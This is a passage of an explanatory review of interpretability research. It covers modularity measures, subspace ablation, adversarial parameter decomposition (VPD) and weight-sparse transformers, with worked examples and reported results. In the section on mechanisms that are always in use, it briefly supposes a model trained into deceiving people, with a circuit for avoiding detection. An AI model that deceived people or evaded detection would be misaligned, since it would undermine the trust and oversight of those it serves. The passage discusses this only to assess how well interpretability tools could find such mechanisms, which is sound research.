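h₁ = h₂ = x₁ and h₃ = h₄ = x₂

and outputs

y₁ = h₁ + h₃ and y₂ = h₂ − h₄

Upstream similarity groups h₁ with h₂, since both carry x₁, and h₃ with h₄. Downstream similarity groups h₁ with h₃, since both affect only y₁, and h₂ with h₄. Ablating h₁ and h₂ removes all the network's information about x₁, while ablating h₁ and h₃ removes y₁ and leaves y₂ intact. Clustering the graph can't choose between these divisions, because the eight connections have equal strength and form a ring, so both divisions have equally low n-cuts.

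Lange and colleagues found that upstream and downstream measures disagreed in trained networks, although measures of the same kind usually agreed with each other. A network can therefore have one set of modules that reflects the structure of its inputs and another that reflects the structure of its outputs. The upstream modules would be useful for finding out what information a network holds, and the downstream modules for removing an ability.

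### Subspaces

All these methods take neurons or weights as the basic pieces. Saha and colleagues instead asked whether two functions become separable after a change of coordinates. They multiply a layer's activation vector h by a square matrix Q and split the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The aim is for function A to depend on z_A and function B on z_B, with all other information in z_rest. To ablate A, they set z_A to zero and multiply by Q⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. They compared three kinds of matrix:

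- A *permutation* only renumbers the neurons, so it works only if each function has its own neurons.
- An *orthogonal* matrix rotates the space, so a module can be a set of directions that each combine many neurons, but the two modules must be perpendicular.
- An *invertible* matrix can also stretch and skew the space, so the modules can meet at other angles. The researchers limited how much it could stretch.

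Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so the search has more freedom at each level, and success means less.

They tested this on recurrent networks with 256 neurons, trained on 11 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. In the Anti task, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the DM1 task, it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some of the networks used the activation function softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. In 2019, Yang and colleagues had found groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues reproduced this difference. For Anti and DM1, 74% of neurons in the softplus network were specialised, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

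They trained Q so that a linear readout of z_A could give the right answers for Anti and a linear readout of z_B could give the right answers for DM1. They then ablated each block at every time step on new trials, and calculated a *double dissociation index*:

DDI = (smaller intended drop in accuracy) − (larger unintended drop)

with 0 in place of any negative result. Suppose ablating z_A lowers accuracy on A by 60 percentage points and on B by 5, while ablating z_B lowers accuracy on B by 50 points and on A by 10. Then the DDI is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

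| Modules allowed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at other angles | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The scores for sets of neurons come from ranking the neurons by how specialised they are. Searching for a better permutation raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08, so its functions really were mixed at the level of neurons, but a rotation separated them fairly well. The practical maximum score is about 0.8 rather than 1, because a network that responded in random directions would still be right about a fifth of the time. The softplus scores are close to that maximum, while the tanh network's 0.47 is a clear but partial separation.

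In another task, the network receives motion and colour together, and a cue indicates which one to report. Across 10 tanh networks, neither permutations nor rotations separated the two functions, but general invertible matrices did, with a DDI of about 0.28. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, no better than guessing, but lowered accuracy on colour only to 84%. Ablating the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion only to 85%.

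The same networks also show that probes can mislead. A linear regression found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion with an R² of 0.77, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network depended on a subspace of around 15 dimensions, which a search for one direction could not reveal.

### Could the method have created the modules?

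Training Q is much like training a probe, so a flexible enough matrix might produce a separation the network does not have. Saha and colleagues checked this in the motion and colour networks. Matrices trained on the real answers had an average DDI of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random matrices that stretched the space equally. DDI is also measured by ablation, so unlike a probe's accuracy, it shows what the network depends on.

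The procedure favours high scores. Training for the 11-task networks started from the ranking of specialised neurons, and the researchers kept whichever saved version of Q seemed to dissociate the tasks best. But similar advantages did not produce high scores when two tasks overlapped. The researchers paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay and, separately, with a version that adds a second source of stimuli for the network to ignore. The DDI never exceeded 0.052 for either pair, even with the best settings.

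That is a good sign for the method, but it narrows the conclusion. The researchers tested only three of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 tasks, and only the pair with no computation in common split into separate modules. Many of the abilities people would like to separate in a language model, such as writing working code and writing malicious code, probably overlap much more than Anti and DM1 do. The modules also weren't self-sufficient in the motion and colour networks, where ablating z_rest, which lies outside both tasks' subspaces, lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%.

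The evidence from vision and language models is weaker. For these models, the researchers trained Q on examples that share one property and differ in another. For images, they combined 800 photographs with 800 artistic styles and looked for one subspace for content and another for style. For language, they used sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical structure. They then tested whether an example's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared the right property.

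In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the best permutation barely separated content from style. An image's neighbours in the "style" subspace shared its style only 1.1 times as often as its neighbours in the "content" subspace did. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible matrix. For content, the corresponding ratios were 1.02, 2.6 and 5.3. Results were similar for several other architectures, but not for ResNets, where the ratios stayed close to 1 even with invertible matrices. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model from 2019, rotations and invertible matrices separated grammar from meaning well, but permutations did not separate them at all.

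Shuffling the content and style labels made the separation disappear, so the subspaces reflect something in the activations. They also predicted activity in the human visual cortex, with the style subspace predicting better in early areas and the content subspace in later ones. But finding neighbours, like probing, doesn't show that the model's later computation uses content and style separately. The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the researchers ablated subspaces and measured performance only in the recurrent networks. They suggest removing the content subspace from a vision model and checking whether it gets worse at recognising objects but can still judge textures.

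Each matrix also separates only two functions, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether the method can divide a network into more than two modules at once. Even if it can, someone would still have to choose all the functions in advance, as they would with a probe.

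## Can the weights be split into separate mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition is a way of looking for a network's parts without choosing their functions in advance. It means writing the weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used it to split up the attention and MLP weights of a small language model. They looked for pieces that meet four requirements:

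1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, the network needs only a few of them.
3. On that input, removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, we could call the whole network a single piece and split it no further. The second requirement assumes that the network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, since a network that used everything equally on every input would have no separate mechanisms to find.

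### Splitting the two-function network

The first matrix of the eight-weight network splits into two pieces:

W₁ = (1/√2) [[1, 0], [1, 0]] + (1/√2) [[0, −1], [0, 1]]

Each piece has rank one, so it measures the input along one direction and writes the result along another. The first measures x₁ and writes it along (1, 1)/√2. The second measures x₂ and writes it along (−1, 1)/√2. On the input (1, 0), the second piece produces nothing, so we can remove all or part of it without changing the output, (2, 0). On (0, 1), we can remove the first piece instead. On (1, 2), the network needs both, because without the second piece the output would be (2, 0) instead of (2, 6).

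We could also split the same matrix by rows:

W₁ = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [0, 0]] + (1/√2) [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

These pieces also have rank one and add up to W₁, but each one now feeds a single neuron. On (1, 0) the network needs both of them. On (1, 1), however, the first produces nothing, and on (1, −1) the second produces nothing. Which split needs fewer pieces therefore depends on the inputs the network usually receives:

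| Usual inputs | Pieces needed, first split | Pieces needed, split by rows |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of x₁ and x₂ is nonzero | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ are equal or opposite | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ vary independently and are rarely zero | 2 | 2 |

We can't tell from W₁ alone which split to choose. In the last row, we can't tell from the inputs either, even though the network still computes two completely separate functions. Parameter decomposition finds parts that a network uses on different inputs, so it can't separate two functions that are always used together.

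The second matrix splits in a similar way:

W₂ = (1/√2) [[2, 2], [0, 0]] + (1/√2) [[0, 0], [−3, 3]]

If only one input is nonzero at a time, the network needs the first piece of W₂ exactly when it needs the first piece of W₁. We can therefore group these two pieces into a component that doubles x₁, and the other two into a component that triples x₂. Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank-one pieces *subcomponents* and the groups *components*. They also developed a way to group subcomponents automatically, but rarely used it because most subcomponents made sense on their own.

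### Why any combination must be removable

It isn't enough to remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check that the output stays the same, because those pieces may cancel each other out. Suppose we add two more pieces to the first split of W₁, K = [[5, 0], [0, 0]] and −K. The pieces still add up to W₁. On the input (1, 0), removing both K and −K leaves the output at (2, 0), so we might conclude that the network doesn't use either. But if we remove only −K, the first neuron rises by 5 and the output becomes about (9.1, −10.6).

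Bushnaq and colleagues give a more serious example. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for each training example that produces the right output on that example by itself, then adds one last piece to make the total equal the original weights. Each example now needs only its own piece, and removing all the others at once does no harm. But the pieces are just a lookup table of the network's outputs. Someone could design them without examining the network's weights, and they would be useless on new inputs. The third requirement excludes this trick, because leaving in some of the other pieces would spoil the output.

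The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of pieces is enough to explain how a network closes brackets, and another how it chooses pronouns. If the pieces a task doesn't need are harmless to it, a network that keeps both sets will do both tasks as before. Researchers could then build an explanation of the whole network from explanations of small parts of its behaviour.

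### From APD to VPD

The first method of this kind was *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which estimated from gradients how much each component influenced the output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so splitting a network of 28 million weights into 10,000 components would have taken 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD) made the components smaller by splitting each matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one subcomponent of it takes 1,536 numbers. Instead of estimating influence from gradients, SPD tested it directly by removing random amounts of the subcomponents that seemed unnecessary.

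These methods recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including mechanisms in superposition and mechanisms spread over several neurons. Other researchers applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on whole language models, they found that random removal missed serious flaws. Their new method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), searches for the most damaging removals.

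VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

where V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads from, U_c is the direction it writes to, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to account for. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

A separate network, the *causal importance function*, takes the language model's activations and gives each subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent there should make no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model needs all of it. VPD tests these claims by multiplying each subcomponent by a *mask*:

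m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.3, it can take any value from 0.3 to 1. The leftover Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work without it.

The language model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance function together, to minimise a weighted sum of five losses:

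| Loss | What it penalises | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions when r is random | 3 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when an optimiser chooses r to do the most damage | 3 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens | 2 |
| Frequency minimality | The sum of gᵖ · log₂(1 + s), where s is the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch | 4 |
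| Size of the leftover | The average squared entry of Δ | 1 |

The first two losses measure changes with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is 2, two subcomponents with importance 0.5 incur a total penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for a single subcomponent with importance 1, so both can be used partly before training settles on one. When p is 0.4, the penalty for the pair rises to 1.52, which favours relying fully on one subcomponent and not at all on the other.

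The frequency loss addresses a weakness of the rank-one condition. Two unrelated mechanisms can share a single rank-one subcomponent if the model uses them at different times, and importance minimality doesn't favour separating them. Suppose the combined subcomponent is fully important on 500 of 1,000 tokens. Its frequency loss, before averaging, is 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480. If each mechanism had its own subcomponent, important on 250 tokens, the total would be about 3,990. This is only 11% lower, but it favours separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula partly by trial and error, and they don't claim it is the best measure of simplicity.

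### Random and adversarial removal

Random masks can miss errors that deliberately chosen masks would find, because small effects tend to cancel. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0, but half of them raise a token's score by 0.1 and half lower it by 0.1. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.3. An adversary can keep all those that raise the score and remove all those that lower it, which changes the score by 5 and multiplies the token's odds by about 150. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial loss, an adversary could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

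But the same example shows that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If a network holds many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones always add a little interference, and an adversary that could select them freely would make every one of them look important. In evaluation, the adversary therefore has to use the same r for a subcomponent across all the texts in a batch. It can still exploit a systematic flaw, but it is much less able to adapt to the accidental noise in one text. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

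### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and it learned to predict text from the Pile, a large and varied collection of documents. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters, and left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. Each token needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%.

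Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to describe, depending on which matrix it belongs to, so all 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million. The description of the whole model is therefore about as long as the matrices it replaces. But the part that matters for a typical token is only 1% to 3% as long as the matrices, and it can be much easier to study.

It is also less accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss on new text, always leaving out Δ, and calculated how far through its own training the original model had reached the same loss:

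| What remains of the decomposed model | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above 0 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The 11.8% is similar to the 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder mentioned earlier, although VPD replaced every layer and the autoencoder replaced only one. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly in size and their training may have differed in compute efficiency.

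The third and fourth rows are a slight problem for the method. Adding random amounts of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents improves the predictions, so together they must do something useful.

Adversarial masks damage the model's predictions much more. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Setting all 24 matrices to zero gives about 67. Removing some combinations of subcomponents that are unimportant according to the causal importance function can therefore almost destroy the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better methods could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

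The causal importance function is itself a large network. Going by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. Researchers rely on it to find out which subcomponents matter on a new text, and nobody has explained how it works. However, it isn't part of the model's computation, and researchers can study a subcomponent's weights without it.

### Is it better than a transcoder?

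Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders that each replace one MLP, and with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can write to several layers at once. They replaced all four MLPs together and measured how much the loss rose. For the same number of active parts, the loss rose less with VPD, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or total active parameters.

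The comparison favoured VPD, though, because VPD trains its subcomponents to preserve the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders to preserve the predictions too, VPD no longer had a clear advantage. With 16 features active per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 under the conditions they had been trained for, while VPD raised it by about 0.42.

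Those transcoders were trained on inputs from the original model. When their inputs instead included the errors of transcoders in earlier layers, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with such errors raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received clean inputs. They had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. With VPD, the loss rose by only 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. We would expect this consistency if VPD's subcomponents are parts of the original computation, and it is better evidence for the method than a low loss in a single test.

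To compare how easy the parts are to interpret, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activated one part and one text that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than the features of transcoders trained on final predictions. This was true only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, because very low values were mostly noise.

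### Splitting and repeatability

Autoencoders and transcoders often suffer from *feature splitting*. If researchers allow more features, training may replace one general feature with several narrow ones, so the number of features depends on the method's settings as well as the network. VPD should avoid this because the narrow pieces would interfere with each other whenever the masks kept several of them.

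The researchers tested this by running VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. Each run ended with about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents in use (on a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972), and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. The number of transcoder features in use, however, grew almost in proportion to the number allowed.

They also checked how often a feature in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. This was true of 57.0% of transcoder features but only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. The VPD figure is less impressive than it looks, because subcomponents from different runs rarely match closely at all. When they repeated VPD with different random starting points, the best match for a subcomponent's output direction had an average similarity of only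 0.48. For complete rank-one subcomponents, the average was 0.28. These values are well above those for untrained subcomponents (0.13 and 0.01) but below those for ordinary transcoders (0.81) and cross-layer transcoders (0.61).

The number of subcomponents is stable from run to run, but the subcomponents themselves vary much more. If VPD were finding the model's one true set of mechanisms, we would expect the same set each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful ways to divide a network. This is possible, as the small network with independent inputs shows. That possibility also means that finding a tidy subcomponent in one run is not strong evidence that the model itself has a part with those boundaries.

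### Attention across several heads

Several attention heads can share a computation, though researchers usually study heads one at a time. VPD can find these shared computations because a subcomponent covers a whole matrix, which contains the weights of every head in the layer.

Suppose c is a subcomponent of the query matrix and d is a subcomponent of the key matrix. If x_q and x_k are the activations at the two positions, a head's attention score is the sum over all such pairs of

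(V_c · x_q) × (U_c · U_d) × (V_d · x_k)

using only the parts of U_c and U_d that belong to that head. The first factor measures whether the current token contains what c responds to, and the last does the same for the earlier token and d. The middle factor comes from the weights. The model also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the middle factor depends on how far apart the tokens are. In the second layer, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents were in use, which makes 720 pairs.

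In one pair, the query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, and the weights between them favour nearby tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. One head in this layer looks like a standard *previous-token head*, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before, but the ablation shows that other heads share the behaviour. Weak evidence suggests that these heads read different information from the earlier token, which would be a reason to use more than one.

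The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and common joining words. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, and different heads cover different distances back. A model could use this to keep track of open brackets or quotation marks, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace what later layers do with the information.

In a third, more selective example, one query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually important after "it" or "there", as in "there is", but not after "she" or "they". This follows from the weights, in which it interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one for "there", "here" and "it". Without a matching word earlier in the text, the query has little effect on attention. The mechanism is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it"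 in a previous sentence. Most of this computation takes place in only two heads, so some behaviour is fairly local even when analysed with VPD.

### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction. When they required only that the prediction hold with all the other subcomponents removed, six were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

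Four of the six use attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost". The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the first four from the original model changed its top prediction to "his", so the model does depend on that part of the mechanism. The six also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

But when an adversary chose which other subcomponents to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The rest of the model contains subcomponents that raise the probability of other words, and the six do not suppress them. When the researchers required the prediction to survive adversarial masks, the set grew to 150 subcomponents. An adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443, so even this set was incomplete. Using random masks instead gave a set of 14, which did as badly against an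 adversary as the set of six.

A second prompt shows how a small set of subcomponents can mislead. After "<u, v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention outputs at "v" from the original model reduces this to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. The researchers then removed the same subcomponents from the set they had found for this prediction. When they also left out everything outside the set, the probability stayed close to 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

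This is a problem for many older studies, because researchers often identify a circuit by deleting as much as possible while preserving the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues think the masks that Csordás and colleagues trained on individual weights probably have the same weakness. Readers have to choose between an explanation short enough to follow and a more accurate list of 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the whole list.

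Such a list also wouldn't be a complete explanation. The researchers drew graphs of how strongly each subcomponent influences others on a particular prompt, but they estimated these influences from gradients, and one can't calculate the model's output from them. To replace the model with an understandable algorithm, someone would also have to explain how the subcomponents interact at each neuron's nonlinear function. Early measurements suggest these interactions may be simpler than they could have been.

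### Changing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a separate mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour without affecting others. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. In the third layer's MLP, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", by changing one of these subcomponents.

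They kept the direction that the subcomponent reads from and replaced the direction it writes to:

UVᵀ becomes −α (u/‖u‖) Vᵀ

where u is the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's readings are negative when an emoticon begins. No training was necessary, and the edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon.

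For comparison, the researchers used LoRA, a standard technique, to train small additions to the same matrix. The training aimed to make the model predict "o" in the same places without changing the surrounding predictions. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both.

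The manual edit was therefore not the most precise way to change the model, but it needs no training examples and a person can see what it does. As Bushnaq and colleagues say, the example was also favourable, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. Most of the behaviours people most want to edit are probably less isolated than completing an emoticon.

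### Mechanisms that are always in use

In an online discussion of the results, one reader questioned whether transformers are sparse enough for this approach. The method looks for components that each matter on only a small share of tokens, but the most important circuits may be useful on many. For example, a circuit for avoiding detection might rarely be active when a model first learns to predict text, but be active much more often if later training made the model deceive people.

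The subcomponents for attending to recent tokens show that VPD can find a mechanism that is almost always in use, but VPD provides less information about such mechanisms. If several subcomponents of the same matrix have an importance of 1 on every token, their masks are always 1, and the reconstruction losses test only their sum. Many other ways of splitting that sum would do equally well on those losses, as in the last row of the table for the small network. VPD could then show that the model depends on the group without showing whether the group is one mechanism or several.

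The frequency loss may make this worse, since it rewards replacing one widely used subcomponent with several that are used less often. The adversarial loss should prevent that when the mechanism is a single unit. Some decompositions also made the opposite error, with one subcomponent taking part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its reading was positive or negative.

The same reader thought small transformers might have complete, sparse explanations that people could understand, because the world these models learn about probably does too. In the 67-million-parameter model, the average token needs about 2% of the subcomponents, which somewhat supports this view. But the model is tiny by current standards, and predicting the word "her" still took at least 150 subcomponents.

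## Does building in sparsity or modules make a network easier to understand?

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a trained network. Another approach is to train the network so that its parts are easier to find, by limiting the connections between neurons or between groups of neurons.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The matrices started out dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell gradually to its target, about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models.

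A dense matrix that connects 2,048 numbers in the residual stream to 2,048 neurons has about 4.2 million weights. If only 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, about 4,200 connections remain, and each neuron has two inputs on average. Spreading one concept over many neurons would take many connections, and with so few available, training tends to keep it in a few neurons.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the program defined the variable as a set or a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.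 They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation.

A circuit here consists of *nodes*, such as single neurons or single coordinates of an attention head, and *edges*, which are the nonzero weights between them. Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model depends on them.

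Counting edges probably overstates the sparse models' advantage, because a dense model has an edge between almost every pair of nodes that can be connected. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, in small transformers trained on simple stories. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

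### Closing quotes and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the token that opens the string. One produces a positive signal for either kind of quotation mark. The other produces a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
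2. A later attention head uses the first signal to decide where to attend and the second to decide what to copy. At the end of the string, it therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

For example, if the opening mark has an attention score of 8 and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0, the mark receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or 99.3%, of the attention. The head's output is then almost exactly the signal for that mark's type.

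The main parts of this circuit have only 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think someone could find such a circuit by following the weights, without any examples of the task. That would be very hard in the one-layer dense model with 331 million virtual weights.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with "]" or "]]". One attention head detects opening brackets but attends equally to every earlier token, so it calculates an average:

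signal = (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens so far)

A second head compares the signal with a threshold, and the model predicts "]]" if the signal is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list has a signal of 1/10 = 0.10 and a nested list has 2/10 = 0.20, so the model closes both correctly. But after 100 tokens, the nested list has a signal of only 2/100 = 0.02, so we would expect the model to incorrectly close it with a single bracket.

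The full model does make this mistake on long lists. The researchers also made it wrongly predict two closing brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. The circuit predicted both errors, even though these inputs were unlike those used to find it. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism than the circuit's small size is.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simple account leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. In their more complex circuits, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

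### Small circuits that mislead

Drori used nearly the same pruning method on his own sparse models and found that it could produce circuits the models did not use. In one test he made up a nonsense task in which "when" should follow a clause about a girl (as in "when rita went to the woods, when") and "is" should follow a clause about a boy. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but the method should not have found any circuit for it.

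Deleting nodes can change what the remaining ones do. In the full model, the attention head that helps choose the pronoun attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit has no nodes to control where the head attends, so it attends equally to every token. The head works only because its remaining nodes respond to names and almost nothing else. One node even changed its meaning, responding positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned circuit.

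These differences matter on new inputs. Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut. But when Drori ran the pruning 100 times, many of the 77 successful runs produced circuits that used the shortcut, and these failed on almost all the same-gender sentences.

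Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values. Using zero gave him smaller circuits, but he later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, which would need around 100 nodes even to choose a pronoun. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of six subcomponents for "The princess lost" with a similar weakness, since it worked only when everything else was removed. Sparse models may still have simpler circuits under a stricter test, but the 16-fold figure doesn't establish that.

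### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks and pruning circuits. They asked whether a person could say when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally receives. For each weight in a sample from the MLPs, they followed four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each token.
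2. Collect the passages with the largest changes, enough to account for 90% of the total.
3. Ask a language model for up to 100 short Python functions that might pick out those places, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".
4. Score each function and keep the best.

The score uses two experiments. In the first, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the description applies, and call the share of the lost performance that returns the *recovery*. In the second, they remove it everywhere except where the description does not apply, and call the corresponding share the *inverse*. Then

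score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.00040. If restoring it where the description applies cuts the increase to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead cuts the increase to 0.00032, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. A random description that applies to 30% of tokens would score about 0.3.

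With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit a particular text by accident. The researchers therefore tested each chosen description on a new sample of text, and then on ten more. Under the strictest test, a weight counts only if its average score over the ten samples is high enough and reliably better than chance.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
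|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12% to 31% of the sparse models' weights have a single short description, but the figures on the strictest test are 15.0% and 9.6%. The sparse models have a clear advantage over dense models on all of these tests, and the advantage held when the researchers used other language models to write the descriptions. About 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample in the sparse models, but only 47% did in Pythia, so a weight's score in Pythia depended heavily on which text the researchers used.

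Many weights barely affect the model, which makes them hard to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The dense models had hardly any weights with such large effects.

The results show that single weights are a much better unit of explanation in sparse models than in dense ones. But a dense model could still be explained well in other units, such as the subcomponents that parameter decomposition looks for.

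The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most use only one token. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when descriptions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could include tokens up to eight positions back. Some of the weights that failed might pass with more expressive descriptions, but so far at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these models have no description that reliably works.

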